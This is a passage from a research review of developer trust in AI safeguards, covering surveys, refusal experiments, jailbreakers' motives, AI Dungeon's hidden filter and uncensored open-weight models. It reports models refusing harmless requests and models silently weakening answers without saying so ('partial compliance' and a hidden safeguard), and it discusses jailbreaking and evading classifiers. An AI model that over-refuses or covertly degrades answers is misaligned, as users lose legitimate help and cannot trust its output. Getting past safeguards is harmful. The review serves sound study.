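Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, down from 49,009 responses the year before, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. However, Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents volunteer, and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

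When developers choose whether to answer a survey, their choices can cause much larger errors than random sampling does. Suppose 40 per cent of all developers distrust AI, but they are half as likely as the others to fill in a survey that asks a lot about it. They would then make up only 25 per cent of respondents, however many people took part.

Recruiting through the website may also miss developers who have stopped visiting because they now ask an AI model instead. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of people visit less for simple questions. Those who have left may well trust AI more than those who stayed. In 2026 Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to use people who create code as a primary part of their job. Comparisons between the two years may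 therefore involve slightly different groups.

The *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025*, run by the programming software company JetBrains, drew on 24,534 developers. JetBrains reached them between April and June through advertisements on several social networks, referrals and its own channels. It offered the survey in ten languages and discarded suspicious responses, such as those from people who claimed to be under 21 with more than 16 years of professional experience.

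JetBrains then weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and use of its products. If users of its products made up 60 per cent of respondents but only 30 per cent of developers, for example, each of them would count as half a person and everyone else as 1.75. The company then cut the share of its own users by a further tenth because it suspected they were still overrepresented. But weighting only works for characteristics whose true share is known or can be estimated. Nobody knows what share of the world's developers resent AI restrictions, so if resentful developers were keener to respond, JetBrains could not have corrected for it.

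This problem is probably worse in surveys about AI. The 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey collected answers from 7,258 developers. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reproduces the organisers' acknowledgement that developers who already use and care about AI were more likely to take part.

### What developers complain about

Developers complain most often about code that doesn't work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers could select any number of frustrations with AI tools. Sixty-six per cent selected answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45 per cent said debugging AI-written code takes more time. The top five concerns in the JetBrains survey were uneven code quality, the tools' limited understanding of complex code, privacy and security risks, harm to developers' skills, and the tools' lack of context.

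Smaller surveys found similar results. Among 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains and often control money, 45 per cent said they distrusted AI output, though 88 per cent used AI tools at least monthly. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), from the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 61 per cent of respondents said agents fail or frustrate them most by making things up. JetBrains published a new edition of its survey in late November 2026. According to *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short item that the Chinese site DoNews labels as machine-written, 58 per cent of developers in the survey have to do extra review of AI-written code.

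None of these figures measures how many developers think a company has restricted their model. The AI section of Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had no question about refusals, unannounced model changes or trust in a provider's safety claims, and its list of frustrations did not include refusals. On that question, 11.6 per cent of respondents, or about 3,650 people, wrote in another problem. Some may have complained about refusals, but Stack Overflow reported all of these answers together as "Other". Even a full breakdown would probably undercount the developers frustrated by refusals, because people are much less likely to write in a problem than to tick it on a list.

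In one question, 28 per cent of respondents agreed that their company's IT or security team had "strict rules" that prevented them from using AI agents. Those rules come from the employer, not the company that makes the model.

### Distrust of answers is not distrust of safeguards

In 2025, 46 per cent of surveyed developers distrusted AI's accuracy, but it would be wrong to cite that figure as a measure of distrust in its safeguards. A developer who has seen a model invent a software package may check every line it writes and still be glad that a classifier stops it from writing malware. Another may trust the same model with important work but think its cybersecurity filter exists only for appearances.

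Distrust of AI-generated code and distrust of AI safeguards can have opposite effects on safety. A developer who distrusts the code will review it and may catch a security hole before customers are exposed to it, while one who distrusts the safeguards may look for a way round them. In 2025, 47 per cent of developers with more than ten years' experience distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 43 per cent of those in their first five years. That small difference is, if anything, reassuring, because experienced developers often approve other people's code.

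Loyalty to a provider is also a poor measure of trust. Stack Overflow found in 2026 that developers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about equally, and that slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. Developers can want to keep using a tool because it is the best available, even if they don't believe what its maker says about it.

The 2026 survey included a question a little more relevant to hidden restrictions, about citing sources. Ninety-three per cent of respondents considered it at least somewhat important that AI tools show where an answer came from. Developers evidently want to be able to check the answers they get. The result doesn't show whether they would care as much about a notice that a different model had answered, since a weakened model is a different problem from a wrong fact.

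Developers accept restrictions they control. Amplify Partners found that the two most common ways of controlling agents were having a person approve their actions and withholding certain permissions. Only 20 per cent of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey who develop with AI use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can see these limits and remove them when they get in the way. They may therefore support limits on AI in general but still object strongly to a provider's classifier that interrupts them without explanation.

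### Why developers run models themselves

With an open-weight model, developers can keep confidential code on their own machines, avoid charges for each request, stay on one version for as long as they like, and pick a version that refuses less. Only the last reason has much to do with resentment of safeguards, so a survey that counts users of open-weight models without asking why they use them cannot measure that resentment.

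In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 3,758 people who built or used agents in their development work named their tools for running them. Of these, 51 per cent had used Ollama, a program best known for running open-weight models on a developer's own computer. In a separate question about agents, 81 per cent of respondents had concerns about the security and privacy of data, and 53 per cent said that cost was a barrier to using some of them. Privacy and cost are plausible reasons for using Ollama, but Stack Overflow did not ask Ollama users why they had chosen it.

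Some people with the same worries avoid AI altogether. According to heise online's *TypeScript on the rise, PHP matures*, 15 per cent of respondents to the 2025 JetBrains survey had worked entirely without it, often because of concerns about data protection or quality. A developer with strong views on privacy might avoid AI or use open-weight models, and neither choice would show what they think about refusals.

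### Questions that would measure these beliefs

A survey could measure beliefs about restrictions with a handful of questions, asked in roughly this order so that the later ones do not suggest answers to the earlier ones:

1. Think of the last time an AI coding tool did noticeably worse than you expected. What do you think caused it? (Respondents answer in their own words, then choose from a safety restriction, cost-cutting, a fault, their own prompt or project, chance, and "don't know".)
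2. What made you think so? (A notice, logs, repeated tests, other people's posts, or a general impression.)
3. In the past 30 days, how often did a tool block or refuse a request that you considered harmless?
4. What did you do first after the most recent one? (Reword it, report it, switch to another company's model, switch to an open-weight model, or give up.)
5. If you use an open-weight model, what is your main reason? (Control, privacy, cost, a stable version, or fewer refusals.)
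6. How likely is it that your main provider would tell you if it restricted an answer?

Another question could measure how support for a safeguard depends on how many harmless requests it blocks. It might describe a filter that stops a model from writing working attacks on other people's software but also blocks some harmless security requests, and ask whether the company should use it. The survey would randomly tell each respondent that the filter blocks 1, 5 or 20 of every 100 harmless requests. If support is high at 1 but much lower at 20, developers mainly object to false alarms. If support is low even at 1, they object to the safeguard itself, and making the filter more accurate would not change their minds.

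Asking a random sample of the public the same question would show whether developers' views are unusual. Developers might be less tolerant of false alarms because they run into them, while most other people are affected only by attacks. Or they might be more tolerant because some of them have had to clean up after an attack.

A general survey could include enough people who do security work to estimate what share of them a safeguard had blocked. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 12,301 people said what they used agents for, and 7.4 per cent of them, about 910 people, named cybersecurity. If those 910 were a random sample, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But a general survey would reach too few of the people Fable's hidden safeguard was meant to affect. Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, and 0.1 per cent of Stack Overflow's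 2026 respondents is 31 people. A researcher would have to recruit the affected group through AI laboratories and conferences instead.

Using a jailbreak usually breaks a provider's rules, so some respondents will not admit to it. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many have used one without asking anyone to admit it. Half the respondents see four harmless activities, such as raising the effort setting, and say only how many they have done. The other half see the same four plus "used a jailbreak". If the averages are 1.90 and 2.05, about 15 per cent have used one. The method needs a large sample. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one activity, splitting the 14,304 people who answered Stack Overflow's trust question would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. With the 1,095 in the Solidity survey, it would be about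 12 points, which is too wide to be much use.

A single survey could not show whether developers blamed safeguards before or after they wanted an unrestricted model, but surveying the same people twice would help. JetBrains could survey its existing research panel in March and again in September, for example, and look only at developers who had not tried an uncensored model by March. If those who blamed safeguards in March were much more likely than the others to have tried one by September, the belief would at least have come before the use. Those who blamed safeguards might still differ in other ways, such as doing more security work and therefore meeting more refusals, so the researchers would need to compare developers who had been blocked about equally often.

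## Experiments on refusals, explanations and trust

Several research teams have tested whether refusals cause distrust by randomly giving people different refusals, explanations or messages and comparing their reactions. Most teams paid members of the public to take part online. None set out to recruit working developers, and one deliberately screened them out, so the results apply to developers only by inference.

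### Which refusals people resent least

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared a brief refusal with three longer kinds, which gave a factual reason, gave an opinion about the request, or suggested an alternative. They ran one study on requests a model is unable to fulfill and another on requests its maker's policies forbid. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked the suggestions.

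*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked eight questions and received four full answers and four refusals, all written in advance by GPT-4o. The refusals included a new kind called partial compliance, in which the model discusses the topic in general terms and leaves out the useful details without saying so. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The averages below are sums of figures from the paper's regression.

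| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Plain refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Participants resented partial compliance far less than any other response. Refusals that gave a reason seemed much more open than plain refusals, but were only about half a point less frustrating. Presumably many participants understood why the chatbot had refused and were still annoyed at not getting an answer.

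Participants rated partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal with a reason, even though it is the only one of the four refusals that hides the fact that it is a refusal. They had not noticed that anything was hidden, so they had no reason to rate it lower. Anthropic's original safeguard for Claude Fable 5 also weakened answers without notifying users, and it caused an outcry once people read about it. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated each reply right after reading it, so the study can't show how they would have felt on learning that the chatbot had held something back.

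Partial compliance would probably work worse for programming. A developer who asks why a login test fails and gets only general remarks about authentication still has a failing test. They can't tell whether a safeguard removed the details or the model didn't know them, and may well conclude that someone has "nerfed" the model. The provider would then get fewer complaints about refusals but more about quality.

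### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues also gave participants a motive for each question. A participant asking how companies prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker who wanted to get past the defences. The researchers report that the motive had a negligible effect on most ratings. Even when participants judged whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the kind of reply mattered far more than the motive.

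Their figures show that refusals lowered satisfaction more for people with harmless motives than for those with malicious ones, although they report the opposite. The regression includes a separate penalty of 0.80 points of satisfaction for replies that don't suit the motive. That penalty applies to every refusal of a harmless request, so a comparison of the two groups has to include it. With it included, a plain refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points for people with a harmless motive and by 2.95 points for those with a malicious one, each compared with a full answer to someone with the same motive. The gap runs in the same direction for the other three kinds of refusal.

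This makes sense, since people who know they mean no harm have more reason to resent a refusal. It also suggests that mistaken refusals damage goodwill more than correct ones. But the participants were acting, and many of the questions were very mild. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, which a chatbot would have no good reason to refuse whatever the user's motive. The study is therefore better evidence about over-refusal than about how people react when a model declines a dangerous request.

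### When explanations stop helping

Developers who work with a coding agent all day may see the same notice many times. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations still help when refusals are frequent. In February 2026, 599 adults in the United States each rated 18 answers to general knowledge questions. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. About half of those who saw refusals got only a statement that the system was unable to answer. The rest also got a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

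When people saw two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw four refusals read each reason twice, so the reasons may have begun to sound like stock phrases. People may also have stopped caring why the system kept failing. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. A provider could address the first by writing more specific notices, but the second would require fewer refusals.

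Refusals did not lower people's opinion of the other answers. Average satisfaction was 3.38 for people who saw no refusals and 3.21 for those who saw two refusals with reasons. Replacing two of 18 ordinary answers with refusals rated 1.91 would produce almost exactly that fall, even if people liked the other 16 answers just as much. Participants' overall ratings of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, did not differ detectably between the groups either.

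People did not consider the answers of a system that sometimes refused more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Training a model only to please users would therefore push it towards guessing.

The system in this experiment refused because it lacked knowledge, not because of a safeguard. People may be more forgiving of a system that doesn't know the answer than of one that won't give it. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rated models substantially lower for refusing on ethical grounds. Only 12.4 per cent of the participants, or about 74 people, had studied a computing-related subject, and the researchers did not report how many worked as programmers.

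### Expecting a worse model

A rumour that a company has "nerfed" its model could produce new complaints without any change in the model, if people judge the same answers more harshly when they expect a weaker model. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, provide some evidence for this. They offered people in the UK a choice between two versions of a fictional model, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both versions were really GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw energy ratings, which were poor for the five-star version and good for the three-star one.

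Of the 173 participants who saw the energy ratings, 68 chose the three-star version. They were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star version, with a median score of 5.33 against 6.00, and they rated the quality of their version lower. The difference in satisfaction was moderate, since a random person from the five-star group would be more satisfied than a random person from the three-star group about 63 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The two groups sent about the same number of prompts, of about the same length.

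Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. But participants chose their own version, and those who gave up two stars to save energy may have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with. Assigning the labels at random would have ruled that out.

A false label does not always change people's ratings. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that a computer mouse had AI support. Participants expected to perform better with it, but their measured performance did not improve, and they did not rate the mouse as easier to use. Some of their comments nevertheless suggested that they had perceived an improvement.

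The researchers suggest that this may be because people are familiar with computer mice. Participants could also see immediately whether the pointer reached the target. If that feedback kept the label from influencing them, developers should be harder to mislead about whether code passes its tests than about whether a design is elegant or an explanation is clear.

AI judges are also influenced by labels showing who wrote an answer. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude preferred its own answers 46.7 per cent of the time when it could not see which model had written them, and 60 per cent when it could. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that AI judges had a bias of around 25 percentage points towards writing labelled as human. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is worse should therefore hide the version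 names from whoever compares the answers, whether that is a colleague, an AI model or the developer.

### Changing what people think a model is

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short message can change how much of a mind people think a model has. They randomly assigned 470 adults to watch a video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Participants then rated the extent to which models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

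On a seven-point scale, people who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference came from ratings of emotional and thinking abilities, since hardly anyone in any group thought models have bodily feelings. People who saw the machine or tool video did not give noticeably lower ratings than people who saw no video. It may therefore be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't.

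All three videos made people more confident in their ratings. Average confidence was 4.95 among those who watched one and 4.47 among those who did not. If forum posts have the same effect, reading a detailed theory about a hidden restriction could make developers more certain without making them more accurate.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same effect on beliefs. This time they also asked people eight hard factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the videos. The machine video made people somewhat more wary of answers that contradicted themselves. They agreed with 57 per cent of these, compared with 62 per cent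 across all groups.

The videos thus had a much clearer effect on people's beliefs than on their behavior. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that beliefs such as "they lobotomised it" lead to unsafe behavior. It also means that a company could correct such a belief without changing what its users do.

People who had seen the companion video also rated models' thinking abilities lower if they had worked with Theta's answers first, so experience seems to have weakened the video's message. Developers have far more experience of language models than these participants, so a short video might affect them less. Chen and colleagues could not test this because they excluded anyone who had or was studying for a computer science degree, or who worked in a related area.

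### Do refusals make people push back?

Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to recover a threatened freedom, often by doing what was forbidden. If refusals provoke reactance, a safeguard could cause some of the jailbreak attempts it is meant to stop.

Few experiments seem to have directly tested whether the wording of a refusal affects users' decisions to attempt a jailbreak. The nearest is on chatbots that give feedback to people trying to change their behavior. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) found that polite feedback made people less angry and less likely to feel that the chatbot was threatening their freedom. Politely worded refusals might have the same advantage, but people may react differently to being denied an answer than to being told to change a habit, and users who feel less angry may still attempt a jailbreak.

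*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan, Zhu et al., 2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted to actual refusals from a chatbot that turned down ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story. Their reactions depended on how far they had got with the work, what they believed about good writing and what role they wanted AI to play. Some accepted a refusal, while others might get round it, for example by using another AI. In an earlier round of sessions, one writer said that a refusal needs "a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable." The study was exploratory, and without a comparison group it cannot show whether refusals made anyone more determined.

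Other evidence on whether refusals drive people to another model is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, willingness to use the chatbot again was 3 points lower after a plain refusal than after a full answer. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, as many as four refusals in 18 answers made no detectable difference to overall ratings of the system. Much of this contrast is probably due to timing, because Zheng and colleagues asked right after each reply, when people had only the refusal to think about, while Nahar and colleagues asked at the end. Developers usually decide to change tools after weeks of mixed results, which is more like Nahar and colleagues' experiment. But they decide to reword a blocked prompt seconds after the refusal, which is more like Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

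If people reword a prompt or switch models after a refusal, they may be doing so because they still need the answer, not out of reactance. To separate the two, researchers could give developers a coding task and make the model fail at the same point for everyone. Half would see a refusal and half a message that the server was down. Both groups would still need the answer, so if the refused group more often tried a jailbreak or switched to an uncensored model, the refusal would be the likely cause. The researchers could also vary whether the refusal gave a reason.

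### Explained removals on Reddit

The best evidence on what people do after an explanation comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes say why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver and colleagues, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users were less likely to have later posts removed when moderators had explained earlier removals. In a passage quoted on MetaFilter, Jhaver argues that moderators can improve a community by educating people instead of punishing them.

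For a related study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within a few hours of having a post removed. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

Explanations may also affect people who see them given to someone else. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large communities to compare users who had seen another user receive an explanation with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one later posted more. Other developers don't see a provider's private notice about a blocked prompt unless the recipient shares a screenshot.

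All these studies are observational. Moderators may take more trouble to explain their decisions to newcomers who seem well-meaning, and those newcomers might have learned the rules anyway. The same problem affects *Who, Why, and How*, a newer analysis of 11.8 million moderation events, which found that people complied more after a bot had moderated them. Bots may enforce rules that are easier to follow, such as requiring a tag in the title. The studies also concern public posts, not prompts. Reddit users can usually read their community's rules, but developers often can't see what triggers a classifier.

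Removals can also fall because some people learn what the rules are for and follow them, while others learn to word their posts so that they get through. Both groups would look the same in the data. An AI company that began explaining its blocks and then saw fewer flagged prompts would have the same difficulty interpreting the drop.

### Reasons that help honest users and attackers

These studies show that explanations can make a refusal seem more open and a removal seem fairer, but they have a smaller effect on frustration. None of the studies measured whether people thought a restriction was really about safety, cost or politics, so whether an explanation stops a developer from believing in a hidden motive remains untested. Developers who already think the company is lying may not believe the explanation either.

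The studies also leave open how much explanations help people who want to defeat a safeguard. That probably depends on what the explanation contains. Suppose a classifier stops a coding agent because the project includes a script for testing password attacks. A notice could say that the company blocks tools for breaking into accounts, which would explain the rule's purpose to an honest developer while giving an attacker almost no new information. If the notice also named the script, the developer could move it out of the agent's reach or report the mistake, but an attacker could disguise that file and try again.

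Companies are well placed to measure this trade-off. They could randomly show developers one notice or the other after a block, then count how many report a false alarm, reword the request or stop using the service. If 10 per cent stop after the vaguer notice, about 3,800 developers in each group would be enough to reliably detect a 2-percentage-point change. To measure the benefit to attackers, a company could hire two teams of security testers, give each a different notice and compare how long they take to get past the safeguard.

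## Evidence on the demand for jailbreaks and uncensored models

Some researchers have interviewed people who attack language models, and others have counted altered models on public websites. None of them tracked whether people's beliefs about a restriction led them to decide to bypass it, so the evidence for a link is indirect.

### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately tried to make models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They first recruited the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaks, then asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included software developers, machine learning engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. All of them said they meant no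 harm, but anyone who did would have been unlikely to admit it.

More than half of the participants attacked models for fun, and many mentioned curiosity. One described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then spending an hour or two trying variations. Another challenged friends and family to get a model to explain how to raise the dead. This kind of curiosity doesn't depend on a belief about why the company restricted the model, because any limit can serve as a puzzle. A clearer explanation of the limit would probably not deter these people.

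Others wanted status. They enjoyed seeing a post spread widely, and one hoped to be offered a job attacking models. One participant thought at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and described swapping ideas with them in group chats as a kind of improvised comedy. Even professionals who tested models for companies borrowed ideas from Twitter. Only one participant recalled being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and only once. People in such a community can earn admiration for a new jailbreak whatever they think of safety training.

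The interviewees rarely mentioned having legitimate work blocked. Reddit provides better evidence of this, as some users there discussed jailbreaks as a way around false alarms. A developer with this motive has to believe that the request is harmless, and is usually in a good position to know. They don't need a theory about the company's motives, although their idea of what blocked the request will affect what they try next.

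Some people seek jailbreaks or uncensored models on principle. One participant wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his company's models under control. The interviews gave this belief some support, since a professional tester could not remember a model that his team had failed to break. Other people object to a company deciding what they may ask. This objection often depends on a folk theory, such as the belief that a safeguard is really political censorship. People who stopped believing that would lose a reason to resist the safeguard.

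A person who wants help with fraud has to get past the safeguard whatever they believe about it. The interviews can't show how common this motive is, because Inie and colleagues set out to study people who shared their jailbreaks openly and without malice. They also didn't report exact numbers for each motive, because they wanted to find the range of reasons rather than rank them.

### The idea of a freer model underneath

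Inie and colleagues also collected participants' metaphors. The most common described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. A few participants talked about it as a captive or servant, and one said it was difficult to get the model to "break out". These metaphors suggest that there is a freer model behind the restrictions, much as "lobotomised" suggests a cleverer one.

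One participant mentioned an "ethics layer" that companies put on top of a model, then corrected himself and said they had baked it in. His first description matches the misconception about a removable safety layer that Lin describes, and his correction is closer to the truth. He evidently knew better but still used the wrong picture in conversation, so a metaphor is weak evidence of what someone believes. Another participant liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons" because the joke was a reminder of how little anyone understood.

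Jailbreaks may also strengthen the beliefs that motivate some of them. The participants published what they found, so companies could fix the vulnerabilities, and many of the methods soon stopped working. Inie and colleagues note that these fixes can make a model's answers blander, which one participant called "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". Users who have never seen the jailbreaks notice only the duller answers, and may conclude that the company has lobotomised the model for no good reason.

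### AI Dungeon's filter

In 2021 a hidden filter in a text game drove some players to services with fewer restrictions. Latitude, a Utah company, had launched the game, AI Dungeon, in December 2019 (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). Players typed what their characters did, and an OpenAI model continued the story. Simonite reports that OpenAI's monitoring then found players whose words led the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once.

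Latitude started testing a filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in some sexual stories. The message made a deliberate restriction look like a fault, and players who could not get an official answer started to speculate.

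The filter also made mistakes. Some players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account on AI Dungeon's help site, Latitude admits that it wrongly banned some players and failed to explain what was happening. It also says that many players were not to blame for the offending content, because players had discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude used to adapt the model. The game could therefore introduce content that led to a player receiving a warning.

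Privacy concerns made the dispute worse, because Latitude's staff would read flagged stories. Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* quotes a researcher who found that almost half of the game's users were involved in sexual stories. Many players who had done nothing wrong would therefore have had stories they did not want a stranger to read.

Some players moved to rival services such as NovelAI and HoloAI. Others set up KoboldAI, an open-source program that they could run on their own computers. Nobody seems to have counted how many players left, or asked whether they left because of the false alarms, the loss of sexual content, the human readers or the company's silence. The players were right that Latitude had added a filter and that it worked badly, though almost all of them would presumably have supported its original purpose.

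In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), it also agreed with OpenAI that prompts that triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked, an early form of fallback. Under the policy in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the company no longer flags, suspends or bans anyone for unpublished single-player stories. Latitude lost its players' trust by running a safeguard badly, and ended up with much less oversight of private play than it had tried to introduce.

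### Hartford's case for uncensored models

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford argued for altering open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. Many of these models had learned to refuse from examples that ChatGPT wrote, so they had picked up OpenAI's choices about what to refuse along with ChatGPT's helpful style. Hartford gives an example in which a user asks for help with a word puzzle about a spy, where the task is to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the model declines to assist with espionage.

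Hartford accepts that OpenAI's safety training is "pretty good" for general purposes, and that public chatbots should not explain how to make bombs. The essay gives four reasons for uncensored models to exist as well:

- People in different countries, religions and political parties should be able to have models that reflect their own values, rather than only those of one American company.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic role-play between adults, or satisfying one's curiosity about a dangerous subject.
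- People should control software that runs on their own machines. In Hartford's words, "It's my computer, it should do what I want."
- Anyone who wants to add their own values to a model needs to start with one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

The argument about control would still apply if every refusal were sensible and the company had explained it perfectly, so it doesn't depend on any folk theory. The argument about legitimate uses depends on how often models refuse harmless requests, which researchers can measure.

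Lin's criticism applies more strongly to the arguments about values, because a model without refusals is still not a neutral base to which each group can add its own views. Hartford also wanted to remove biased answers, and one reader asked how anyone could identify them without adding their own bias. But Hartford can still make the weaker argument that a model without refusals is easier to adapt than one that keeps refusing, even if it isn't neutral.

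Another argument at the time was that uncensored models perform better. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* reported that one ranked among the top models on a public leaderboard, and suggested that too much safety training reduces a model's ability. A high rank alone can't show this, because the models on a leaderboard also differ in size, data and original training. Studies reviewed in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that removing a model's refusals did not substantially lower its performance on general tasks. Uncensored models are therefore still useful, but this finding doesn't show that removing refusals improves them. If refusals had been holding back much greater ability, scores should have risen noticeably.

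### How many altered models there are

People have since published thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Besides Sokhansanj, two groups have tried to count them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

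| Study | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models that the researchers identified as uncensored | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested removed safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |

Each study used a different definition, so the totals do not show a trend. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would also have found models adapted for storytelling. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Even the largest figure in the table is less than 2 per cent of the language models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched.

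The number of uncensored models has clearly grown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month after that.

At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Distribution was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the compressed copies, which run most easily on an ordinary computer. One of the three belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Uncensored models are incidental to that work, so the student can be important to their supply without having any view on censorship.

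Downloads are harder to interpret. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. But roughly 20 million of those were for Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered base model from the French company Mistral AI. Sokhansanj also warns that the number of downloads is not the number of users. Hugging Face may count the same user again whenever a new machine fetches the model, so a developer whose test server downloads a fresh copy every night could add 365 downloads in a year.

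Sokhansanj also tested the altered models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Twenty of them complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. The gap is large enough to show that most of these altered models had lost their safeguards. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. However, a compliance rate doesn't show whether the answers would have worked, and a small model may comply with a request it can't carry out well.

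### When the censorship was real

Users were right that DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, censored topics sensitive in China, and another company then set out to remove the restriction. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, censored only about 13 per cent of the prompts that R1 had censored. Some of that difference comes from the test itself, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored.

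The American AI search company Perplexity soon released an altered version of R1 called R1 1776. eWeek quotes the company as saying it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the bias and censorship. The censorship was partly a practical problem. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan. A model that won't discuss Taiwan is little help with that question. The release was also a statement of principle, as its name refers to the year of American independence.

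Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to the page that accompanies the model. Human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. The company also checked that the model could still reason and do mathematics.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for topics that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 refused, instead of using a fixed list of questions. In a copy compressed to store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, they found ten politically sensitive topics that the model still would not discuss. When they asked it to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it replied that it could not answer. The uncompressed copy refused none of the ten topics.

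A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed copy but served customers the compressed one. Compression, which companies use to save computing power, had accidentally brought back a restriction, so these refusals resulted from both politics and cost-saving. A customer who met one in March could easily have concluded that the company had only pretended to remove the censorship. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

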